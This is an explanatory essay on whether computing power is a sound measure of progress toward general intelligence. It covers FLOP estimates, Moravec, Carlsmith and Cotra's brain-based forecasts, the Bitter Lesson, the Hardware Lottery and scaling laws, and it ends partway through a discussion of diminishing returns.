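# Should progress towards general intelligence be measured by computing power? The case for other criteria

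## What does it mean to measure general intelligence by computing power?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks, unlike systems that only play chess or recognise faces. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, and it became popular in the 2000s. It still has no agreed definition. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, attribute this to conflicting values, because deciding which behaviour counts as intelligent partly involves deciding which behaviour is worth having.

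Progress towards general intelligence is hard to measure because the target is undefined. It is easy, however, to compare systems by compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building and running them. People who describe a new model by its size, or a company's plans by the gigawatts its data centres will draw, are describing progress by its inputs. Whether we can learn anything about intelligence from those inputs depends on the kind of claim someone is making, and the claims are easier to tell apart once the arithmetic of compute is clear.

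### Compute and how to estimate it

A language model is in effect a long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets. In the first and usually largest stage of training, the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count is the total number of these operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second.

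The usual estimate of training compute is short:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of 6 for the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how the error would change if each number in it changed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that this backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one because it computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values. The 2 FLOP forward and 4 backward add up to 6 FLOP per parameter for each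 token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to NVIDIA. The estimate is therefore 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations every second would need about 200 years to do this, which is why companies train on many thousands of chips at once. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model, and the formula yields the same total.

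The shortcut ignores most of the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones in the text. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) comes out 12 to 20 per cent higher for three Llama 2 models. The shortcut also needs care with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. For these, *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters, so Trinity Large enters the formula with 13 billion parameters although it has 400 billion in total. Later stages of training add more computation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training then strengthens the patterns behind the good ones. For each token the model writes, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for the forward pass that writes it, 2 for a second pass to score it against a reference copy of the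 model, and the standard 6 for the update. The total is about 10 FLOP per parameter if training uses each token once.

Errors of this kind matter little when the models compared differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Treating parameters and compute as the same thing is a more serious mistake. The table combines the worked case with figures from *UberWeb*, from Meta and from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

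| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | *Emergent Abilities* |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | *Emergent Abilities* |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ | *Emergent Abilities* |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | *UberWeb* |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | *UberWeb* |
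| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | worked case |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |

Ranking models by size can give a different order than ranking them by training compute. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, yet the two took almost the same compute to train. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took about five times as much compute to train.

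All of this concerns training compute, which a developer uses once per model. Inference compute is the computation a model performs each time it answers. By the same reasoning, it is about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token that a 70-billion-parameter model reads or writes. The total for one question can vary widely, because a developer can let a model write long chains of reasoning or make many attempts before answering. Science News reported in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 cost about $30 per task on a set of visual puzzles in an efficient setting and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. Anyone who proposes to measure intelligence by compute has to say which kind they mean, and for a model like o3 the training figure alone would leave out a good deal of the compute behind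 its answers.

### Three claims about compute

Arguments about compute often slide between three claims that need different kinds of support.

The boldest interpretation defines intelligence as the amount of computation a system uses. No experiment could refute this definition. Even if a small model outperformed a large one at everything, anyone who accepted the definition would still have to call the large one more intelligent.

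A second claim is that compute predicts intelligence. Here compute is a proxy, measured because it tends to rise with intelligence. The claim is empirical and can be more or less accurate. It can hold for one family of models and fail for another, and testing it requires a measure of capability that is independent of compute. Its main support comes from scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute.

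The third, administrative claim is that compute can be a useful legal threshold. Some laws attach duties to AI models above a set number of FLOP. A legislator can defend such a threshold without believing that it marks any level of intelligence, just as a speed limit can be useful although speed is not the same as danger. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, from two quantities it has to choose anyway. The threshold works if it covers most of the models the law is meant to regulate without imposing too great a burden.

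Suppose that two models took equal compute and one is plainly more able. This counts against the definition, which rates them equal. For the prediction, it is an error, possibly a small one. The trigger may still be working as intended if the law was meant only to decide which developers must file a report. An objection can therefore defeat the definition without refuting the other two claims, and evidence for the prediction does not help establish the definition.

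### Does anyone define intelligence as compute?

Published definitions of AGI rarely include a FLOP count. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues group this definition with Nils Nilsson's "employment test", which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. They list it alongside definitions that require physical skill, such as the ability to make coffee in an ordinary American home, and definitions that require human-like mental processes.

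In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind graded AI systems on a scale from "No AI" to "Superhuman". Their lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, told Scientific American that the group looked at what systems can do and deliberately set aside how they do it (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). OpenAI's internal scale, which Fortune (2024) described, has five levels, from lowest to highest: conversational AI, human-level problem-solving, agents that take actions, systems that aid invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. Neither scale depends on computing power, so a system running on a laptop could in principle reach any grade.

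One definition of AGI is based on profit. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI under terms that would end its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on their undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to the report, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, published by The Decoder, presents the profit figure as an addition to the definition in OpenAI's charter. On either account, compute matters to the test only as a cost, and spending more on it would make the threshold harder to reach.

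The test did not last. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the clause, though OpenAI did not put it so directly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come closest to defining intelligence by compute. In his blog post *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and said these resources were chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. On a log scale, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If a model reaches a certain level with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the next step up takes ten times as much, and the step after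 that takes ten times as much again. Training compute rose about 120-fold from GPT-3 to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which is slightly more than two of these steps.

Read literally, the sentence equates intelligence with an input, but it works badly as a definition and Altman does not use it as one. One quantity can "roughly" equal another only if each can be determined separately. Altman also appeals to the accuracy of scaling laws, and a definition would not need that evidence. Scaling laws predict a model's error on text, and Altman himself makes the inference from that to "intelligence". Earlier in *Three Observations*, he describes AGI by its abilities, as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

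His second observation makes the literal reading even harder to accept. He writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Some of that fall may reflect cheaper chips or thinner margins. But if better methods account for any of it, the same intelligence needs fewer resources than it did a year earlier, and the equation can hold only for the methods in use at a given time. The sentence is best read as a bold version of the second claim, that compute and the other resources predict ability.

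Few formal definitions equate intelligence with computing power, so critics of compute-based measures are mainly objecting to a habit in how people talk, forecast and invest. In a September 2025 post, Altman wrote that "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer", and set out a plan for a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. Forecasters have dated the arrival of human-level AI by comparing computer hardware with estimates of the brain's. Investors hear from Altman's third observation that, given the value of rising intelligence, there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. People can make these arguments without believing that a FLOP count is intelligence, but the arguments encourage them to answer questions about ability with figures about hardware. If that habit is mistaken, it can misdirect a great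 deal of money.

### The overfitting charge

Critics might say that the field has overfitted its idea of intelligence to its hardware. In statistics and machine learning, a model overfits when it matches the cases it learned from so closely that it does badly on new ones. Researchers detect this by testing the model on data they held back from training. Kaplan and colleagues collected about 23 billion tokens of web text and reserved 660 million for testing. They found that the penalty from overfitting follows a regular pattern, in which a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data to avoid it.

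Applied to the field, "overfitting" is a metaphor, and it is of little use until we say what each part stands for. A rule people use to judge intelligence, roughly "more compute, more intelligence", may have overfitted. The training cases are the systems from which people learned that rule, mostly neural networks of broadly similar design, trained on large bodies of human-made data and scored on tests that resemble that data. Among these systems, compute and scores rose together.

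New cases are those in which things that used to vary together no longer do. One is a task that training data could not have covered, such as an unfamiliar game whose rules a system has to work out as it plays. Another is a system that uses a different method to reach the same scores with far less computation. Humans are a third, since they are the usual standard for general intelligence and people did not choose that standard by counting operations.

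Compute would fail as a measure of general intelligence if heavily trained systems did no better than lightly trained ones on unfamiliar tasks, or stayed far below ordinary people however much compute their developers added. Lower scores alone would not show failure, because they could still improve with compute. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text that differed from the training set, such as books and Wikipedia, the error was higher by a roughly constant amount but still fell in line with the error on the original kind of text. The relationship held, although moving from web pages to books is a modest change.

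This charge against the field differs from a more common complaint, that individual models have seen the test questions. Science News notes that OpenAI funded a difficult mathematics benchmark and had access to its data while developing o3. If that access inflated o3's score, new questions would fix the problem. The charge against the field would remain even if no model had seen the questions, as long as the tests were all of one type. The two problems may also compound each other, because a larger model trained on more text has more chance to memorise answers, which would make compute look like a better guide to ability than it is.

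To be fair, critics who make this charge have to fix the tasks in advance, measure how people do on them, and accept the result if systems built by scaling succeed. Scientific American cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever machines cross them. Critics who choose new tasks only after machines have succeeded at the old ones can never be wrong. Defenders of compute also face a difficulty, because successive models usually differ in method as well as in compute. Success on new tasks would show that the prediction of failure was wrong, but not how much of the success was due to compute.

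## How did computing power become the field's yardstick?

People who wanted to predict when machines would match human intelligence had no measurements of progress in abilities such as common sense, but they did have figures for the speed and price of calculating machines going back to 1900. Their predictions about intelligence therefore tended to become predictions about hardware. Later, AI researchers noticed that their most successful methods were often those that made the best use of more computation, and chip designers and investors built an industry around those methods.

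### Matching computers to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, observed that AI programs tended to improve at the pace at which researchers got faster machines. Hans Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his evidence came from 30 years of computer vision. He measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A program running at 1 MIPS could track a white line, and one running at 100 MIPS could follow a road. He then estimated where the human brain would fall on this scale, starting from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

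1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. It processes about ten images per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

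Moravec thought that human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He extended the trend in computer prices and expected suitable hardware in the 2020s.

The step from retina to brain is the weakest because it depends on what one scales by. Moravec scaled by size, but by his own figures the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion. Scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's total by only 1,000 and make the final estimate a hundred times smaller. He also checked his answer against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth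 might have seemed just as plausible, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also made forecasts of this kind. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the basic objection to them, that a computer as powerful as the brain still needs software, which may be very hard to create. Both Kurzweil and Moravec knew this. Moravec replied that learning would take over from programming as computers became more powerful. For example, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS.

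In research for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. He compared this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build one, but a better design might need far fewer.

Carlsmith's main method is to count signals between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per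 cent.

Carlsmith also revisited the retina. It does much more than detect edges and motion, and recent neural networks that predict its signals suggest that matching it takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. He treated this as only weak evidence that his main range was too low, because the networks may use far more computation than the task needs.

By 2020 hardware of roughly this power was already on sale. A chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would reach Carlsmith's central figure. The Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 400 times that figure. Having this hardware did not give anyone a machine with human abilities, so a forecast had to account for the resources needed to produce the software as well as to run it.

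### From running a brain to training one

Machine learning made it possible to include software in the calculation, because training turns computation and data into programs that nobody knows how to write directly. Forecasters could now ask how much compute it would take to train a system with human-level abilities.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to forecast transformative AI (TAI) from computing power. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra meant by this a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford them. She based the training estimate on "biological anchors", which are different ways of counting the computation that produced human intelligence.

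Her lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs while its owner grows up:

1. She took the brain's speed to be about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a figure that drew on Carlsmith's research.
2. She supposed that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP.
4. She then raised this about 1,000-fold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, because AI systems learn less efficiently than people do.

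Cotra says she chose the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", though she had reasons for a large one. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with knowledge built in by evolution, such as a rough sense of what faces look like, which a machine would have to acquire some other way.

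She doubted the lifetime anchor even after this adjustment because it implied a substantial chance that a transformative model would need less compute than AlphaStar had used. Several companies could already have paid for much larger training runs, and she thought they would have done so if the result were that valuable. Later models support part of her doubt. GPT-3 took about a third of the unadjusted estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 38 times that estimate without causing change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

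The evolution anchor instead counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, roughly 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP every second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution.

The table gives the medians and weights in Epoch AI's summary, after all of Cotra's adjustments. For the neural network anchors, the "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. It ranges from one second to about 32 years.

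| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
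| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was too low. The highest anchor's median is ten trillion times the lowest, and better measurements of the brain would do little to narrow the gap. Most of the gap comes from different answers to what counts as training a human mind, a question about intelligence that researchers have to settle before they can count the FLOP.

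The combined forecast put the arrival of transformative AI at around 2050. By 2022 Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. One reason was that she had come to think AI could be transformative if it automated most AI research, even if it could not yet do most other work, which reduced the compute she thought it would need.

Cotra's larger error was about algorithms. She came close on how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and Astral Codex Ten puts the actual improvement at about 200 per cent. Compute itself also grew faster than she expected. As a result, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year, while her assumptions implied about 3.6-fold. Over five years, her assumptions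 imply a 600-fold increase, and the actual rate gives a 140,000-fold increase.

The same mistake affected the original case for using compute. Epoch AI listed several reasons for Cotra's choice. One was that compute is easier to measure than data or algorithms, which lack standard units. Another was that compute had grown 10 billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved only 44-fold since 2012. The 44-fold figure came from a study of image recognition. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's error came from relying on that study, because the task was easy and had little left to improve, while progress on harder tasks was much faster. The forecast did well on how much compute developers would buy but badly on how much they could do with it.

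### The Bitter Lesson

Forecasters treated compute as a limit on what AI could do. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that compute also explained which methods had succeeded. He wrote that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research was that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin.

His explanation depends on the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan a project as if the available compute were fixed, and then one of the few ways to improve a system is to build in what people already know about the problem. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more compute becomes available. A system built this way gains little from it, while a method based on search or learning keeps improving.

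Sutton's main cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many chess researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, and Sutton recounts that most of them were dismayed when methods that relied on massive, deep search beat Kasparov. Speech recognition had moved in a similar direction by the 1990s. Moravec described a 1992 program, Sphinx II, that learned its word detectors automatically from hundreds of hours of recordings. In Go, AlphaGo Zero learned from about 5 million games. In vision, networks that learned what to look for in images replaced detectors that people had designed.

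Sutton's lesson is about which methods succeed, and it does not define intelligence, because he judges methods by their results, such as a won chess match. It also applies only to methods that can use more computation.

Deep Blue shows that a machine can have a lot of computing power and little general ability. On Moravec's scale, its chess chips were about 30,000 times as powerful as the computer in Navlab, a robot vehicle that could follow roads, but Deep Blue could do little besides play chess. Its victory supports Sutton's claim about methods, but a ranking by compute would have placed it far above Navlab, which had abilities it lacked.

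The four cases are also limited as evidence. Sutton chose them after the results were known, and each has a clear measure of success. They show that hand-built knowledge often lost where researchers could supply more search or data. It is less certain that the pattern extends to abilities that are hard to score.

### The Hardware Lottery

Sutton saw the success of compute-heavy methods as a sign of merit. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google Research, suggested that some of it was luck. She uses "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. A good idea can also lose because the machine it needs does not exist yet.

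Her earliest example is the analytical engine, a programmable machine that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he struggled to make parts precisely enough. Other people rediscovered ideas such as the stored program a century later, when electronic components made it possible to show that they worked.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. By her account, researchers invented backpropagation, the backward pass of training, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, which suit images. Most of the necessary ideas therefore existed decades before the field widely accepted deep networks, which have many layers, as promising.

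Hooker attributes much of the delay to the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in most computers. A neural network mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, which involves many simple operations that could run at the same time. A CPU handles complicated sequences of instructions well, but it runs them largely one at a time and moves data to and from memory through a narrow channel. Training a network with many layers quickly used up that channel's capacity.

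The solution was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games and animation that performs many simple operations in parallel. Researchers began to use GPUs to train neural networks in the 2000s. According to Hooker, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

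Software mattered as well, because until the mid-1990s AI researchers preferred LISP and Prolog, programming languages that are good at handling logical expressions. These languages suited symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as facts and explicit rules, but were awkward for neural networks. Several specialised computers of the 1980s, including the Connection Machine and those of Japan's fifth-generation project, also favoured logic programming.

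Capsule networks are a more recent case. They were designed to correct weaknesses in convolutional networks, which have trouble with rotated objects and with how the parts of an object fit together. They use unusual operations that run reasonably well on CPUs, but performance drops sharply on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips, which are optimised for multiplying grids of numbers. Hooker takes this finding from a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard and argues that an idea that does not suit the chips is much harder for researchers to test. She does not claim that capsule networks are the future of vision.

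This led Hooker to ask how far researchers would "implicitly overfit to ideas that operationalize well on available hardware". She was asking about researchers' choice of methods, while the overfitting charge in the previous section is about how people judge intelligence. The choice of methods affects that judgement, because people who base their idea of intelligence on the winning systems will be basing it on methods that suited the available hardware.

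### Did neural networks win because they were better?

A suspected hardware lottery is difficult to prove because, as Hooker acknowledges, it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Some kinds of evidence could help.

One way to isolate the effect of hardware is to run the same idea on different machines. The comparison between 16,000 CPU cores and four GPUs comes close to this. It shows that the choice of chip can greatly change the cost of training a neural network, but not that neural networks were better than other methods, because neither team tested any others. The effect of hardware is harder to isolate over the longer history, because software improved and datasets grew in the same years that GPUs arrived.

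Researchers could compare methods by the number of operations they need as well as the time they take. Suppose a capsule network and a convolutional network reach the same accuracy. If the capsule network needs fewer FLOP but more hours, the chips are slowing it down. If it needs more of both, unsuitable chips cannot fully explain why it is slower. A fair test would repeat the comparison at several sizes, because a method that does worse at a small scale may do better at a large one. It would also require well-written software for both networks, and the software for convolutional networks has already had years of work.

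As Hooker argues, suitable tools can help an idea become popular, but the decline of symbolic AI is some evidence that success doesn't depend only on luck with tools. For decades symbolic AI had the favoured programming languages and some purpose-built machines, yet neural networks overtook it with the help of chips designed for other uses.

Today's chips are harder to interpret. At first, GPUs suited neural networks by accident, but engineers now design chips for neural networks because the networks have proved useful. When a method and its hardware develop together, a good fit between them may be a result of the method's success as well as a cause.

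The answer also depends on what "better" means. A method that runs well on chips a company can buy is better for that company if it has to choose a method this year. The same advantage may be irrelevant to someone who wants to know what intelligence requires, because nothing about intelligence guarantees that it will suit the chips of a particular decade. The hardware lottery is therefore compatible with the claim that compute predicts ability, but it suggests that the claim may hold mainly for methods that suit GPUs, since researchers have mostly tested it on those methods.

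A FLOP count can also miss the difference Hooker describes. Two methods may perform the same number of operations while one takes many times longer because its operations do not suit the chip. A ranking by FLOP would treat them as equal, although the slower one would be much more expensive to develop.

### Why compute stays central

Compute appeals to planners because its effects are fairly predictable. Before paying to train a larger model, a developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much it will reduce prediction error. There is no similar way to predict the effect of a new idea, which may work very well or not at all, so the people who approve budgets have little evidence to judge it by until someone has tried it.

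The economics of chips also favour established methods. According to Hooker, a new generation of chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. It makes commercial sense only if it will be used for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrate on models that already have paying customers. Their chips make those models cheaper to run, which brings in more customers and strengthens the case for designing the next chip around the same models.

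Access to hardware is also unequal. Hooker cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost more than $12 million. Few university groups can spend that much on one experiment, so most alternative methods are never tested at large scale. Researchers can then easily mistake the lack of evidence for a sign that these methods do not work.

Another advantage of compute for investors is that a company can buy it directly, unlike a discovery. The company can order chips and report how many it has installed.

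These incentives would exist even if scaling were not the best route to general intelligence. Large spending on compute is therefore weak evidence that ability depends mainly on compute, though the spending may still be justified.

### The dissenters and the evidence for scaling

Some prominent researchers think the field has concentrated too heavily on scaling. François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. In his view, the company had encouraged leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and had drawn attention away from everything except large language models. Both effects could plausibly have slowed progress, but the number of years is a guess because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without OpenAI.

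Ilya Sutskever's dissent matters because his work helped establish scaling. He co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network whose success strengthened the case for large neural networks, and he co-founded OpenAI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as dividing recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and as saying that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He still expects researchers to need a lot of compute, but does not think adding more to the existing recipe will be enough.

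Before he left Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, said: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). His new company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which learn how an environment behaves so that a system can predict the results of its actions. LeCun's preferred design compresses what it observes into a more abstract form, discards unnecessary detail and makes its predictions in that form, rather than trying to predict every word or pixel. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a Meta model of this type, learned to move objects it had not seen before.

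Other new companies are pursuing world models or reinforcement learning, and Transformer reports that at least one will not say what it is doing. Many of their founders are struck by how little experience people need to learn something. The article's writer had to log 50 supervised hours to get a driving licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is not quite fair, since a teenager has spent years learning about objects and movement before she first drives. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people learn in a way that current systems do not.

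So far the record favours scaling. Hooker warned in 2020 that many areas of AI were seeing smaller returns from larger models. In one of her examples, nearly doubling a vision network's parameters raised its accuracy only from 78.8 to 80 per cent. But language models kept improving as developers added compute, and Astral Codex Ten's review found that scaling laws had mostly held. The one notable break it found in the trend was that progress sped up around 2024, when developers began to let models use more compute while answering.

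Transformer likewise finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and describes the opposing view as largely a hunch. The dissenters could still be right, because most of their methods have yet to receive comparable money and compute. World models are already used to generate images and train self-driving cars, but it is still unknown whether they can match language models across a broad range of tasks. Language models might also reach AGI, by some definition, before any alternative is ready.

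## How well does computing power predict what a system can do?

Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses text, but most people care more about whether it can write a working program or plan an experiment. Compute predicts these abilities much less reliably than it predicts how well the model guesses text, and both relationships change as methods improve.

### The scaling law in numbers

Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 3 if that probability was 5 per cent, and about 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. Researchers average the losses over a large sample of text that the model did not see in training.

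Kaplan and colleagues found that if a developer divides its compute well between a larger model and more text, the loss falls as a small power of the compute:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) puts the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much as the model before. Since 70^(−0.05) ≈ 0.81, the formula implies that each step cut the loss by about 19 per cent, and the two together by about 35 per cent. Nobody measured these reductions directly. The largest model that Kaplan and colleagues trained had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so GPT-4 is far outside the range they tested.

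The formula must eventually fail, because it lets the loss approach zero and nobody can always know the next word of a text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a form that allows for this:

loss = floor + a × compute^(−α)

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, a is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the avoidable part of the loss shrinks. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the floor at 1.9 for their data and found an exponent of 0.093. They cite 0.154 for the experiments behind Chinchilla, which used different data and split text into tokens differently. The table shows how much loss each exponent leaves after an increase in compute.

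| Compute multiplied by | Total loss left (exponent 0.05, no floor) | Avoidable loss left (exponent 0.093) | Avoidable loss left (exponent 0.154) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 81% | 70% |
| 70 | 81% | 67% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 53% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 28% | 12% |

With the largest exponent, halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times the compute. But if the floor is 1.9, no amount of compute could bring a loss of 3 down to 1.5. The millionfold figure describes the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, but it is a poor guide near the floor.

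Extrapolation has already misled developers once. Kaplan and colleagues advised them to use most of any extra compute for larger models. With ten times the compute, their formula gives a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla researchers later found that the two should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. The prediction that loss would keep falling still held up.

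### Is scaling brute force?

Ord concludes that scaling is extremely inefficient. He measures accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so the required compute rises with the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows as a fixed power, but that power is rarely higher than 3. Ord finds an even worse pattern in OpenAI's results for o1 on a difficult high-school mathematics contest. The model's accuracy rises in a straight line on a chart that shows compute on a log scale, which means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required. Methods that try every possible answer often behave this way.

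Some defenders of scaling accept these numbers but reject the complaint about diminishing returns. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note on gwern.net, argues that returns have always diminished, and that "diminishing returns" should mean returns worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, a developer that pays for 70 times the compute and gets a 19 per cent lower loss has no reason to be disappointed.

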